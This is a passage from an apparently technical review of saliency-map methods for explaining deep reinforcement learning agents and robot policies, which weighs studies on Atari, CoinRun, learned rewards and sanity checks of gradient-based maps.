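Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found a natural counterpart to the hint pixels. They trained agents on 47 levels of the side-scrolling game Sonic the Hedgehog, with a reward for moving forward, and tested them on 11 new levels. Saliency maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner, as well as clouds and background textures. These features all correlate with progress through a level. For example, the timer advances as Sonic does, and the background moves backwards as he runs forwards. Song and colleagues use the term observational overfitting for when an agent fits image features that have no bearing on how the game works.

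They trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached a training reward of 5,000, the level to which they had trained the agents that saw the full picture. When they trained agents with a black rectangle over the scoreboard, the average reward on the new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, where the standard deviation between runs was 40.

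Agents with the full picture may not have used the scoreboard, even though an agent can learn from it alone. The black rectangle is better evidence, because if the scoreboard had been misleading agents, they should do better on new levels without it. But both experiments used newly trained agents. Song and colleagues do not report changing the timer for the agents whose maps had marked it, or testing the clouds separately.

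They also give a linear example that shows why training performance cannot reveal this kind of reliance. Let $s$ be the true state of the game, and let the observation consist of two views of it. The view $W_c s$ is the same on every level, while $W_\theta s$ changes from level to level. Neither view loses any information, so $W_c^\top W_c = W_\theta^\top W_\theta = I$. If the best action is $Ps$, then on a single training level every policy of the form

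$$a = \alpha P W_c^\top (W_c s) + (1-\alpha) P W_\theta^\top (W_\theta s) = Ps$$

chooses the best action, whatever the value of $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$ the policy uses only the view that carries over to new levels, and with $\alpha = 0$ it uses only the one that does not. No amount of watching it on the training level would distinguish the two.

The derivatives do distinguish them. The slope of the action is $\alpha P W_c^\top$ with respect to the first view and $(1-\alpha) P W_\theta^\top$ with respect to the second, so a gradient map shows $\alpha$. This is the best case for the claim that saliency shows what a policy relies on, and it requires a linear policy, whose slopes are the same everywhere. In a deep network the slopes vary from image to image, and they can be zero for a feature that matters, as with the coin and the wall.

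Song and colleagues also prove that, in a one-step version of the problem, gradient descent never removes the part of the policy that depends on the changing view. We should therefore expect some reliance on irrelevant features even when the relevant ones would be enough.

### Editing the network to test a map

A more direct way to check a map is to alter the trained network and see whether it fails in the way the map implies. Researchers did this in 2020 with an agent for CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin. The game generates its levels at random, so the agent could not succeed by memorising them.

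The researchers applied integrated gradients to a hidden layer instead of the pixels, with a baseline of zero. This credits each of the layer's detectors, at each position, with part of the value estimate. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to summarise the many detectors as a few recurring combinations, several of which corresponded to a kind of object, such as a buzzsaw, a coin or an enemy moving left. The resulting map shows where each kind of object is and whether it raised or lowered the value estimate.

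Such maps can explain odd moments in play. At one point the agent's estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame. The map traced the jump to the background, where the network had treated a curved yellow-brown shape next to a wall as a coin.

The researchers then made the agent partly blind to one kind of object at a time. If $v$ is the combination of detectors that responds to buzzsaws, the matrix

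$$I - \frac{v v^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes whatever part of the layer's response lies along $v$. They built this matrix into the weights of the next layer, so that no later layer received the buzzsaw signal. They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and counted the failures by cause:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
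| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

This is stronger evidence than the maps alone because the prediction could easily have been wrong. Removing the supposed buzzsaw feature raised deaths by buzzsaw about 34-fold and left other causes of failure about where they were. The removal would have changed little if the feature had only accompanied buzzsaws without affecting what the agent did, and it would have caused many kinds of failure if the feature had been important for playing in general. The edit also shows an effect on the agent's actions, whereas the original analysis explained only its value estimate.

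The other edit was less precise, since failures caused by enemies moving right also rose. This may be partly because enemies can change direction.

The buzzsaw feature, too, explained only part of how the agent detected buzzsaws. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent hit a buzzsaw in 32.20% of levels, far more often than the edited agent did, so the edited agent must have had some other way of detecting them. The agent did use the feature, but a person who took the map as a complete account would have expected the edited agent to hit buzzsaws much more often than it did.

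The same researchers propose a diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network tends to form features that people can interpret if, and only if, its training is varied enough at the relevant level of abstraction. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the interpretable features picked out objects. An agent trained on few levels can succeed by memorising details, so it does not need a general buzzsaw detector.

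They tested the idea by training agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels. Two researchers judged what percentage of each agent's features were interpretable. The agents trained on 100 levels completed 62 to 64% of new levels, and the judges rated between 4% and 53% of their features interpretable. The agents trained on 100,000 levels completed about 99% of new levels, and the judges rated between 70% and 96% of their features interpretable. The judges disagreed widely about some agents, and they could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. The researchers themselves call the hypothesis highly unproven.

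If narrow training makes a policy's features harder to interpret, broken policies may be hard to diagnose. For example, a new tablecloth might break a robot arm policy trained on 50 demonstrations over a single tablecloth, and that policy's features would also be among the hardest to interpret. Pixel maps may be less affected, since Song and colleagues' maps highlighted the scoreboard in agents trained on only 47 levels.

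### Measuring reliance during training

When researchers judge a few maps by eye, they can easily choose the ones that fit a story. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) reduce the maps to each object's share of the saliency and track those shares through training. They call this share "attention", though it has nothing to do with attention layers.

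They mainly use layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that starts from the network's output and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing each unit's score among its inputs according to their contributions. They apply it in two stages. The first gives each unit $k$ in the last hidden layer a score $R_k(x)$ for its part in the output, and they keep the set $S$ of units that together account for 90% of the total. The second gives each pixel $p$ a score $R^{(k)}_p(x)$ for its part in the activity of unit $k$. The score of an object $o$ is then

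$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in o} R^{(k)}_p(x)$$

where $X$ is a set of 50 labelled inputs. Using the same 50 at every checkpoint means that any change in the score comes from the weights. It does not mean that every difference between objects reflects what the agent has learned. In their version of Pong, doubling the size of the ball raised its share before training had even begun.

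They trained agents on four Atari games with four algorithms. DQN and QR-DQN learn to estimate Q-values from a store of past experience, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly using recent play. In Breakout, saliency first shifted from the bricks and the score display towards the ball and paddle in all the agents, before their scores improved noticeably. The bricks' share of saliency later climbed back to about 60% in DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed near 20% in A2C and PPO agents.

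Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall, which altered a similar number of pixels but had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This intervention tested the trained agents directly, and the results were what the shares would suggest.

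Another experiment varied how much past experience DQN agents stored. As the store grew, the bricks' share rose from about 25% to about 60%, and the agents became more vulnerable to recolouring. The link was weaker for QR-DQN, so the store cannot be the only cause. These results are averages over just three agents per setting.

In a custom version of Pong with two balls, the balls' shares of the saliency also matched the agents' choices. In trials where an agent could reach either ball but not both, agents mostly went for the one with the larger share. Some agents had trained with a second ball that never earned them any reward, but it kept some of the saliency and they still sometimes went after it.

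The results are less clear for a simulated arm that presses coloured buttons. The buttons received a larger share of the saliency in agents trained with moving buttons than in agents trained with fixed ones. Beylier and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents with fixed buttons relied on sensing their own joint positions. But the agents with moving buttons performed far worse, averaging −4.5 against 76.4, so the two groups differed in more than what they relied on. When the team repeated the comparison using plain gradients, the difference was in the same direction but the statistical test was inconclusive.

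So the shares predict which groups of agents a particular change will hurt. Beylier and colleagues mention forecasting robustness and generalisation as a future use, but they do not examine whether an agent's shares early in training predict its later failures in untested scenes.

Their method also needs someone to list the objects beforehand, and the standard score leaves out the background. For the kitchen robot, an engineer would have to suspect the tablecloth already to put it on the list.

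### Current robot models

Most of this evidence comes from small convolutional networks playing games. In 2019, Song and colleagues noted that most networks used for this type of reinforcement learning had fewer than a million parameters. The agents of Greydanus and colleagues had four convolutional layers and a memory, and the CoinRun agent had five convolutional layers. In 2025, Beylier and colleagues' Atari agents still had three. OpenVLA, a VLA that researchers now study, has seven billion parameters. Success on the small agents is a reason to try saliency on a VLA, but it does not show that the maps will be as informative there.

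Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, use a saliency score on π0.5, a successor to the π0 model from the tablecloth trials. STAR is a way of altering a VLA as it runs, without retraining. In the last third of the network's layers, it blends each layer's update with those of the layers before it, so that information about the task object is less likely to fade before the network produces an action. Zhao and colleagues wanted to know whether this made the action depend more on the object. They measured the share of the gradient that falls on it:

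$$S = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{object}} g(p)}{\sum_{p \in \text{image}} g(p)}$$

Here $g(p)$ is the size of the derivative at pixel $p$.

The derivative must be taken of a single number, but π0.5 outputs a chunk of movements, so Zhao and colleagues average the chunk into one movement $u$. They then measure how far $u$ goes in its current direction, holding that direction fixed, which gives the same derivative as the length $\lVert u \rVert$. A pixel that would make the arm move farther along its current course therefore scores high. One that would only turn the arm sideways scores zero, so the map could miss a tablecloth that pulled the arm off course.

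The object's share of the gradient rose with STAR on all five parts of LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that varies the conditions of household tasks. The success rate of π0.5 rose on only two of them:

| What differs from training | Success without STAR | Success with STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | 92.8% | 92.6% |
| Colour, texture or size of objects | 66.2% | 67.0% |
| Starting positions | 9.2% | 7.2% |
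| The task itself | 6.8% | 18.8% |
| Background, lighting or textures | 65.8% | 65.0% |

Three of these differences amount to at most four runs in 500, so chance could explain them. The large gain came when the task changed. A larger share of saliency on the object brought no improvement when the background changed, which is the closest match to a new tablecloth.

Zhao and colleagues calculated the share for many images and compared it with and without STAR, rather than only displaying maps. But they did not test the share by intervention. In a separate experiment, they masked the task object with the image's average colour and measured how much this changed a late hidden layer. The relative change was 5.6% without STAR and 8.7% with it. Masking the object had about twice the effect of masking an equal area elsewhere, so damage to the image alone does not explain the change.

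That experiment supports the claim that STAR makes the network's internal state more sensitive to the object. It does not validate the gradient share, because it measures a hidden layer rather than the robot's movement. One could test the share by masking the object in many scenes and checking whether the movement changes most where the share is highest.

The weights in the model's attention layers were nearly the same with and without STAR, so an engineer who used them as a saliency map would have concluded that STAR changed almost nothing.

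## The view that saliency only suggests hypotheses

Greydanus and colleagues inferred from a bright paddle on a saliency map that their Pong agent had learned to exploit the game's determinism. Atrey and colleagues argue that such an inference needs to be tested with a separate experiment.

Their argument starts from how a frame comes about. The game keeps a state, such as the positions of the ball and the bricks. A drawing process $F$ turns that state into pixels, the network turns the pixels into action scores, and a long run of actions makes up the behaviour that people watch:

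$$\text{game state} \xrightarrow{\;F\;} \text{pixels} \to \text{action scores} \to \text{behaviour}$$

Saliency methods intervene on the pixels after the game has drawn them. Blurring the ball or covering a ghost with a grey square usually creates an image that $F$ could not produce from any game state. The network never trained on such images, so its output on them may have little to do with how it treats real frames.

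A game-playing agent can give an action high probability even when a person would immediately recognise that the image did not come from the game. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes a method that generates a whole altered frame in which the agent would act differently, instead of masking part of a real one. Because the agent's action probabilities were no use for judging these frames, the researchers asked people how closely the frames resembled the game.

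The other weak point is the step from pixels to concepts. Suppose a map of Breakout is bright around a gap in the bricks. The agent may be aiming at the gap, responding to missing bricks in that one column, or responding to anything at all in that part of the screen. The map would look the same in each case. This problem would remain even if the map passed the tests that randomise a network's weights to check whether its maps depend on them.

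### The survey

To see how researchers use these maps, Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency method. In 11 of the papers, they found 46 claims about an agent based on a saliency map. All 46 interpreted the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 (87%) also proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three of the claims were accompanied by any further experiment.

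Some of the claims are hard to test. One paper stated that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would count against a "misunderstanding". Another described an agent in the racing game Enduro as celebrating in advance, because its saliency map shifted from the cars to the mileage counter near the end of a stage.

Two of the three tested claims came from Annasamy and Sycara, who suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions. They put an extra pellet next to a path the agent had followed in training. The agent left the pellet and made its usual moves. Adding a pellet takes little work, and the agent could easily have eaten it.

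More than half of the 46 claims come from two papers, with 17 from one on Enduro, Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite and eight from Greydanus and colleagues. The list also leaves out the hint-pixel experiment, which did test whether maps can expose a known dependence. The survey is good evidence of how researchers wrote about these maps before 2020, but it doesn't estimate how often they were wrong, since a claim without a follow-up experiment may still be true.

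### A template for claims that can fail

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every such claim in one form:

$$X \text{ is salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned } R, \text{ resulting in } B$$

Here $X$ is a set of concepts that a person can identify in the image, $R$ is what the agent has supposedly learned to represent, and $B$ is behaviour over many frames. "The agent aims at tunnels" becomes "the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, resulting in moving the paddle to hit the ball towards it." For a robot arm, one might write that the tablecloth is salient, so the arm has learned to find the toy by its contrast with the cloth, resulting in reaches that miss when the pattern changes. An experiment could contradict either claim.

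The test is to change the game state and render the new frame. What the network has learned stays fixed, so if $R$ causes the bright region, the region should stay bright after any change that preserves the concept. Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which researchers can set every part of the state. They trained agents with A2C on Breakout and Amidar, and made saliency maps by blurring patches, by masking whole objects and by taking gradients. They measured an object's saliency as the average over a box around it.

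### The tunnel in Breakout

A tunnel is a gap through the wall of bricks. A ball that gets through it bounces around behind the wall and clears many bricks. Tunnelling is one of the best-known examples of apparently strategic play by a trained network. In the original frame, the saliency map was bright at the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues then moved the bricks and the tunnel sideways together. The tunnel's saliency faded when it moved left and grew when it moved right. The paddle was on the right of the screen, so they also moved the paddle and ball to the far left, in case the tunnel's position relative to them mattered. The map still did not show the original pattern. When they mirrored the bricks, with or without the ball and paddle, the resulting maps were not mirror images of the original.

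So the bright patch depends on where the tunnel lies on the screen, not just on the tunnel's presence or its position relative to the ball and paddle. It would have been wrong to conclude from the first map that the agent recognises tunnels in general.

The experiment does not rule out the narrower claim that the agent learned to aim at the tunnels it normally digs. A policy need not be symmetric under reflection just because the game is. The convolutional layers apply the same detectors everywhere, but the fully connected layers after them have separate weights for each position, and only training could make those weights treat left and right alike. This version of Breakout is deterministic, so an agent that always digs on one side may rarely have encountered a tunnel on the other. Atrey and colleagues allow for this narrower claim by concluding that the hypothesis fails for some possible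 tunnels.

The experiments also measured saliency, not aim. The template's $B$ was a movement of the paddle, and one could test that directly by placing gaps in different columns and counting how often the agent sends the ball through them. Some of the shifted walls may also never arise in ordinary play. They are better test images than blurred frames because the game can draw them, but they can still be unfamiliar to the agent.

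### The score in Amidar

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. One explanation is that the agent had learned a kind of lookup table that it could use to pick its next move from the score. Because the game is deterministic, the score shows roughly how far the agent is along a familiar route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, leaving the rest of the game unchanged, and followed the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples.

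The agent lost reward to different degrees, usually by dying early, while the score stayed about as salient as before. For each change, the team correlated the difference in reward with the difference in saliency:

| Change to the displayed score | Masking objects | Blurring patches | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | – |
| A random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
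| One number for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and counts down | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Atrey and colleagues write that for object masking only one of the four correlations is statistically significant, but in their table three have p-values below 0.001 and only the one for the fixed score, with a p-value of 0.20, is not significant. This discrepancy matters less than it might seem. Successive frames of a game resemble each other, so 1,000 of them carry much less information than 1,000 independent measurements, and the p-values are probably too small. The analysis also set saliency to zero once an agent had died, which could create some correlation by itself. Even at face value, a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

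The map correctly marked the score as important, since play suffered when the researchers altered the score. An engineer who had used the map to choose what to test first would have chosen well. But the map could not show how the agent used the score or how much a particular change would harm play.

The result does not refute the lookup-table hypothesis either. By the test described above, saliency that persists through a change to the game state counts as evidence for the hypothesis, and here it persisted through four changes. An agent that uses the score to work out where it is would still read the score after someone scrambled the digits, but it would make the wrong moves. To test the hypothesis properly, one could show the agent the score from a later point on its route and check whether it makes the moves that belong there.

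Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) later reported a similar case in Pong, in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The agents' maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, the only moving objects in the game, which suggested that the agents were playing for sensible reasons. But when the opponent's paddle was invisible, though still playing, the scores of agents trained with PPO fell to the level of random play. Agents trained with DQN had similar drops.

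Delfosse and colleagues got the idea for this test from a different kind of agent, which chooses its actions with a readable decision tree. The tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball, so the heights of its paddle and the ball have a correlation above 0.99, and an agent can use one in place of the other. When the team retrained the tree-based agent without the opponent in its inputs, it played well whether or not the opponent was visible, so hiding the opponent's paddle doesn't make the game too hard to play.

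As with the score, the maps had marked the feature that mattered. They misled people because they also marked the ball, and because an agent that plays well would be expected to attend to its opponent. A map can't show whether the agent uses the opponent's position to beat it or to find the ball. Hiding the opponent's paddle is an imprecise test, though, because the deep agents had never seen a screen without one, and the unfamiliar image alone might have made them play worse. Delfosse and colleagues also ran a test in which the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball. This breaks the link between the opponent's height and the ball's without removing anything from the screen, and the agents played worse in that test too.

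### Enemies in Amidar

In the remaining case study, Atrey and colleagues watched videos in which enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to notice nearby enemies and avoid them. The researchers recorded the distance and saliency of all five enemies over 1,000 frames. Then they moved salient enemies nearer to the player or farther away and measured the saliency again.

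With object masking, the impression mostly disappears. Only two enemies show a statistically significant correlation between distance and saliency, and the correlations have opposite signs (−0.275 and 0.119). The table lists −0.298 for another enemy, but its p-value of 0.35 fits a correlation of about −0.03, so −0.298 is probably a typo. When the researchers moved the enemies, no correlation was significant, and none exceeded 0.063 in magnitude.

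For the blurring method, "at best a very weak effect" would describe the results better than the paper's statement that there was no correlation. In the recorded frames, all five enemies were more salient when closer, as the researchers had first expected. The correlations were weak, between −0.19 and −0.32, so distance would explain at most about a tenth of the variation in saliency. After intervention, the link remained only for the enemy with the most data, at −0.126.

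The experiment shows why saliency videos should be judged carefully, because a viewer remembers the bright enemy that was close and forgets the bright one that was far away. A simple correlation exposed most of the error before anyone modified the game. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether the agent avoids enemies, since the team did not measure avoidance. They measured distance as horizontal plus vertical steps, which ignores the layout of the passages, so an enemy could count as close without having a quick way to reach the player. An agent might also stay safe in a deterministic game by following a timed route, without looking at the enemies much.

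### More games and more algorithms

Atrey and colleagues tested one training algorithm on two games, and they call their choice of model arbitrary. That is enough to show that a natural reading of a map can be wrong, but not how often such readings are wrong or whether agents trained in other ways would have done better. Their method is also limited in practice for agents with memory, because repeated interventions would interfere with what the agent remembers.

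Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took the same kind of intervention much further in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. By editing the memory of Atari games as they run, they built more than 224 variations across more than 33 games. Many variations make the game easier. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, one variation stops all the cars. They tested agents trained with six algorithms on 15 games, with one variation each. Even the most robust type, IMPALA, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. About 130 people played the original games and then the variations, and their scores rose on 13 of the 15. Some of that rise may come from practice, since everyone played the original first, but practice cannot explain why the agents got worse.

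Blüml and colleagues agree with Atrey's team that saliency maps help find the regions that decide an action, but that only altering the environment can expose a shortcut. Their experiments make it much harder to dismiss the Amidar result as a quirk of A2C, since agents of every type they tried depended on details that people could do without. But they did not compute maps for all these games and compare them with the failures, so their experiments add more evidence about the agents than about the maps. A drop in score also does not identify the shortcut. If an agent fails to get a chicken across a road of parked cars, it may have relied on the cars' motion, or it may never have seen traffic stand still.

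The brick-recolouring experiment by Beylier and colleagues comes closer to testing the maps themselves, and its result is compatible with the Amidar result. They compared agents that relied on the bricks to different extents, and the saliency maps distinguished these agents. In Amidar, Atrey's team compared different changes to one feature for agents that relied on it throughout, so there was little difference in reliance for the maps to show.

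### When the action is the wrong thing to explain

A saliency map can correctly explain a policy's actions and still mark features that make no difference to its success. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, object that most saliency methods explain the network's output, whereas the network was trained to maximize reward. For example, a car that swerves left by 0.12 to avoid a collision gets the same reward as one that swerves by 0.15. A map that explains the exact action will include features that only affect which of the two values the network outputs.

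Their alternative is a learned mask that tries to preserve the reward. Let $a$ be the policy's action on the full image and $\tilde{a}$ its action on the masked one. They train the mask generator $g$ to maximise

$$-\big(R(s,a) - R(s,\tilde{a})\big)^2 - \alpha \lVert g(x) \rVert_1$$

so the mask may change the action freely as long as the reward stays the same, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly it has to shrink. The simulator gives no derivative of the reward with respect to the action, so they train $g$ by reinforcement learning.

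They compared the two kinds of mask on a driving policy in the Duckietown simulator. The road has a white line on each side and a yellow line in the middle. A mask trained to preserve the action, using the method of Shi and colleagues, highlighted all three lines. The mask trained to preserve the reward usually highlighted only the right-hand line. They then erased each line in turn and averaged the policy's performance over 100 random seeds. The policy drove about as well without the yellow line, slightly worse without the left line, and much worse without the right line.

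Yang and colleagues describe the policy's attention to the yellow line as redundant and even "fake", but their follow-up suggests a milder description. When they added two more yellow lines to the road, the actions on masked images matched the original actions more closely, and when they removed the line, the match got worse. They infer that the line helps the car locate itself precisely. If so, the steering does depend on the yellow line and the map was faithful, though the dependence did not lower the return.

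One of their arguments is weaker than it looks, because a policy trained without yellow lines can still react to one, much as a robot arm can react to a tablecloth that was absent from its training. They retrained the policy on roads without a yellow line, found that the action-preserving mask still marked the line, and concluded that the mask must be wrong because the policy could not be using the line.

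Matching rewards is difficult when rewards are rare. In Pong, only 1.36% of steps bring any reward, so on nearly every frame almost any action would match, and there is little signal for training the mask. Comparing rewards over several steps, as one version of the method does, should help. On three other Atari games, policies that saw only the masked image earned similar returns with either kind of mask: 2,802 against 2,755 in Enduro, 2,561 against 2,357 in Seaquest and 738 against 740 in Space Invaders. Yang and colleagues concede that action-based maps help people predict an agent's next action, and they suggest using both kinds. The reward-based mask is more relevant to finding which feature broke a policy, but it requires a simulator or some other source of rewards.

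### Maps of learned rewards

When nobody can write down the reward, a network can learn to predict it from human behaviour or judgements. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) made saliency maps of such networks in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They trained the networks on the true rewards of simple games, so noisy human data could not cause any faults.

Michaud and colleagues' first example is a good case for saliency as a source of hypotheses. An agent on a small grid earns 1 for reaching a goal block, which lies in one of two corners, and 0 otherwise. The reward network takes as input the frames before and after each move. The gradient map was bright almost only in the second frame, where an agent that has reached the goal covers it. They guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal is visible in the second frame and 1 if none is, instead of the more obvious method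 of finding the goal in the first frame and checking whether the agent now stands there.

The researchers tested the guess with frames made by hand. With no goal anywhere, the network's output was close to 1, though the agent had reached nothing. With two goals, one of them under the agent, it was close to 0. With many goals, it was negative. The map had ruled out the obvious rule and shown the researchers which frame to examine, but it had not revealed the actual rule. They recommend using maps to suggest hypotheses and hand-made frames to test them, because maps are quicker to make.

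However, the map was a poor guide to how well agents would learn from the network's output. Michaud and colleagues moved to a grid that always has two goals, where the output was about 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere. Those values are wrong, but agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, because the output was still higher at a goal than elsewhere.

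Much larger changes to a reward can be just as harmless. Multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the best policy the same. So does adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$, for any function $\Phi$ of the state. Over a whole run, the additions cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

as long as $\Phi$ is bounded and $\gamma < 1$. What remains depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot affect. A saliency map of the altered reward would mark every feature that $\Phi$ depends on, though none of them changes what the agent ought to do. Conversely, swapping the rewards of the best and second-best outcomes may barely move the output and still change the policy completely.

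In Seaquest, the most salient feature for the reward network was the score display, which changes at the same time as the reward. In Breakout, where the display lags by one step, the map highlighted the ball. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score from the screen, the Seaquest network's predictions became much noisier, as one would expect from the map, while the Breakout network's predictions did not change. New agents trained on the noisy Seaquest predictions earned 540 points, 24% less than the 712 earned by agents trained with the score on screen. Agents trained on the true reward had an even larger drop when the score was removed, from 1,746 points to 934, or 47%.

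## Whether gradient-based maps are faithful to the policy

Greydanus's team and Atrey's team disagree about what a person can conclude from a bright region on a saliency map. Both assume that the network responds to that region, but for gradient-based maps even that assumption needs checking. Some of these maps hardly change when someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and others can change completely while the network's behaviour stays the same. Researchers found most of these faults in image classifiers. They have run few comparable tests on policies, and those described here all use Atari games.

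### Maps that hardly depend on the weights

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the network's weights are replaced with random values. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights of Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, one block at a time, in 17 steps from the output down to the input. After each step, they made a new map of the same photograph and compared it with the original map. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed a great deal. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, produced nearly the same maps even when every weight was random.

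A companion test randomises the training data instead. The team shuffled the labels of two sets of small pictures, handwritten digits and clothing, and trained networks until they got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network has memorised its training pictures and does no better than chance on new ones. Its plain gradient maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels, but guided backpropagation still marked most of each digit as positive evidence.

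Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, a classical filter that outlines sharp changes in brightness without a trained network. They also show how an architecture alone can produce edges. In a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results, the derivative at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are on. In a uniform region all nine are in the same state, so every pixel there has the same derivative. The derivatives therefore vary only near edges, whatever the filter's weights.

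Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why guided backpropagation is so insensitive. Consider a network with one convolutional layer of $N$ random filters $w_i$, followed by ReLUs and random output weights $V_i$. The signal that travels back to one patch $y$ of the image is

$$s(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} h(V_i)\, w_i\, \mathbf{1}[w_i^\top y > 0]$$

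where $h(V) = V$ for the plain gradient and $h(V) = \max(V, 0)$ for guided backpropagation. Only filters with $w_i^\top y > 0$ contribute, and these all lean towards the patch, so their average points in the direction of $y$ itself. Guided backpropagation gives them coefficients that are never negative, so the sum is roughly a multiple of $y$, and the map is a copy of the image. In the plain gradient, the coefficients are negative as often as positive. The copies cancel, leaving noise.

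For filters that cover 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, on the order of a thousand filters are enough to bring the estimation error below 0.1. Nie and colleagues extend the result to deeper networks and to networks with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each neighbourhood. The proof does not carry over directly to trained weights, but in a trained classifier, guided backpropagation still gave almost the same map whichever class score was used. If the same happens in a robot policy, the maps for "left" and "right" will look alike, and neither can be used to explain why the arm went left.

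Rosynski's team, who favour guided backpropagation for debugging, reply that the edge-detector objection does not seem to apply to game-playing agents. One of their Seaquest agents stayed at a fixed depth and shot at whatever appeared there. The guided backpropagation map of its advantage stream was strong around one fish and almost blank around two others, though an edge detector would have outlined all three. The team take this as a sign that the agent ignored everything at other depths. Maps of the value and advantage streams also differed on the same frame, which could not happen if a map depended only on the image.

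These observations show that the weights influence the map, but not by how much, because the team judged the maps by eye and did not randomise the weights. They are also compatible with a milder version of the objection, that the map may show what the network can detect rather than what drives its actions. Random filters point in every direction, but trained filters cover a narrower range, and a patch that no filter responds to drops out of the copy. Another finding also fits this version. The team expected Grad-CAM to emphasise the fish that the agent was about to dodge or attack, but found no visible relation between the highlighted features and the chosen action.

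### Disputes over the randomisation tests

Passing the tests is weaker evidence than it first appears. Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps partly with SSIM, a standard index for comparing images. One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of maps $A$ and $B$ within a small window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance near zero, so when $C$ is small they score close to zero, the best possible result in this test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, conclude that the test cannot separate the effect of new weights from the amount of noise in a method. Plain gradients are noisy, which may be part of the reason they do so well.

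Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should still partly resemble the original. When only the upper layers are randomised, the lower ones work as before. If those lower layers do not respond to the flat surface of a lake, nothing above them can, so the lake should stay dark on the map. When the team randomised single layers of a network with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, its class scores remained correlated with the original ones, so a map that changed completely would have overstated the change in the network.

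They then measured faithfulness more directly, by blurring patches of each photograph in the order given by the map and recording how the classifier's output changed. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation did clearly better than plain gradients and integrated gradients, which reverses the ranking from the randomisation test. This is only partial evidence that guided backpropagation is faithful, because in a photograph with one main object, any method that outlines the object will rank the right patches highly, even if it uses no information about the network.

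*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) avoids that problem by putting two objects in each picture, such as a digit and a shape, and training separate networks to name one or the other. Faithful maps should then differ between networks given the same picture. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both marked the object that determined the label, and both produced maps that looked different from those of a random network. On these tasks, the tests gave no reason to prefer either method. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method that leaves the backward pass unmodified was sensitive to randomizing the network's weights, though the results depended on how the researchers drew the random weights.

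Greydanus and colleagues used a similar design for policies in their hint-pixel experiment, but they made their maps by blurring the input rather than computing gradients. A gradient-based version would be easy to run. One could train two robot policies on the same scenes, one to act on the cloth's colour and the other on the toy's shape, and check whether their maps differ accordingly.

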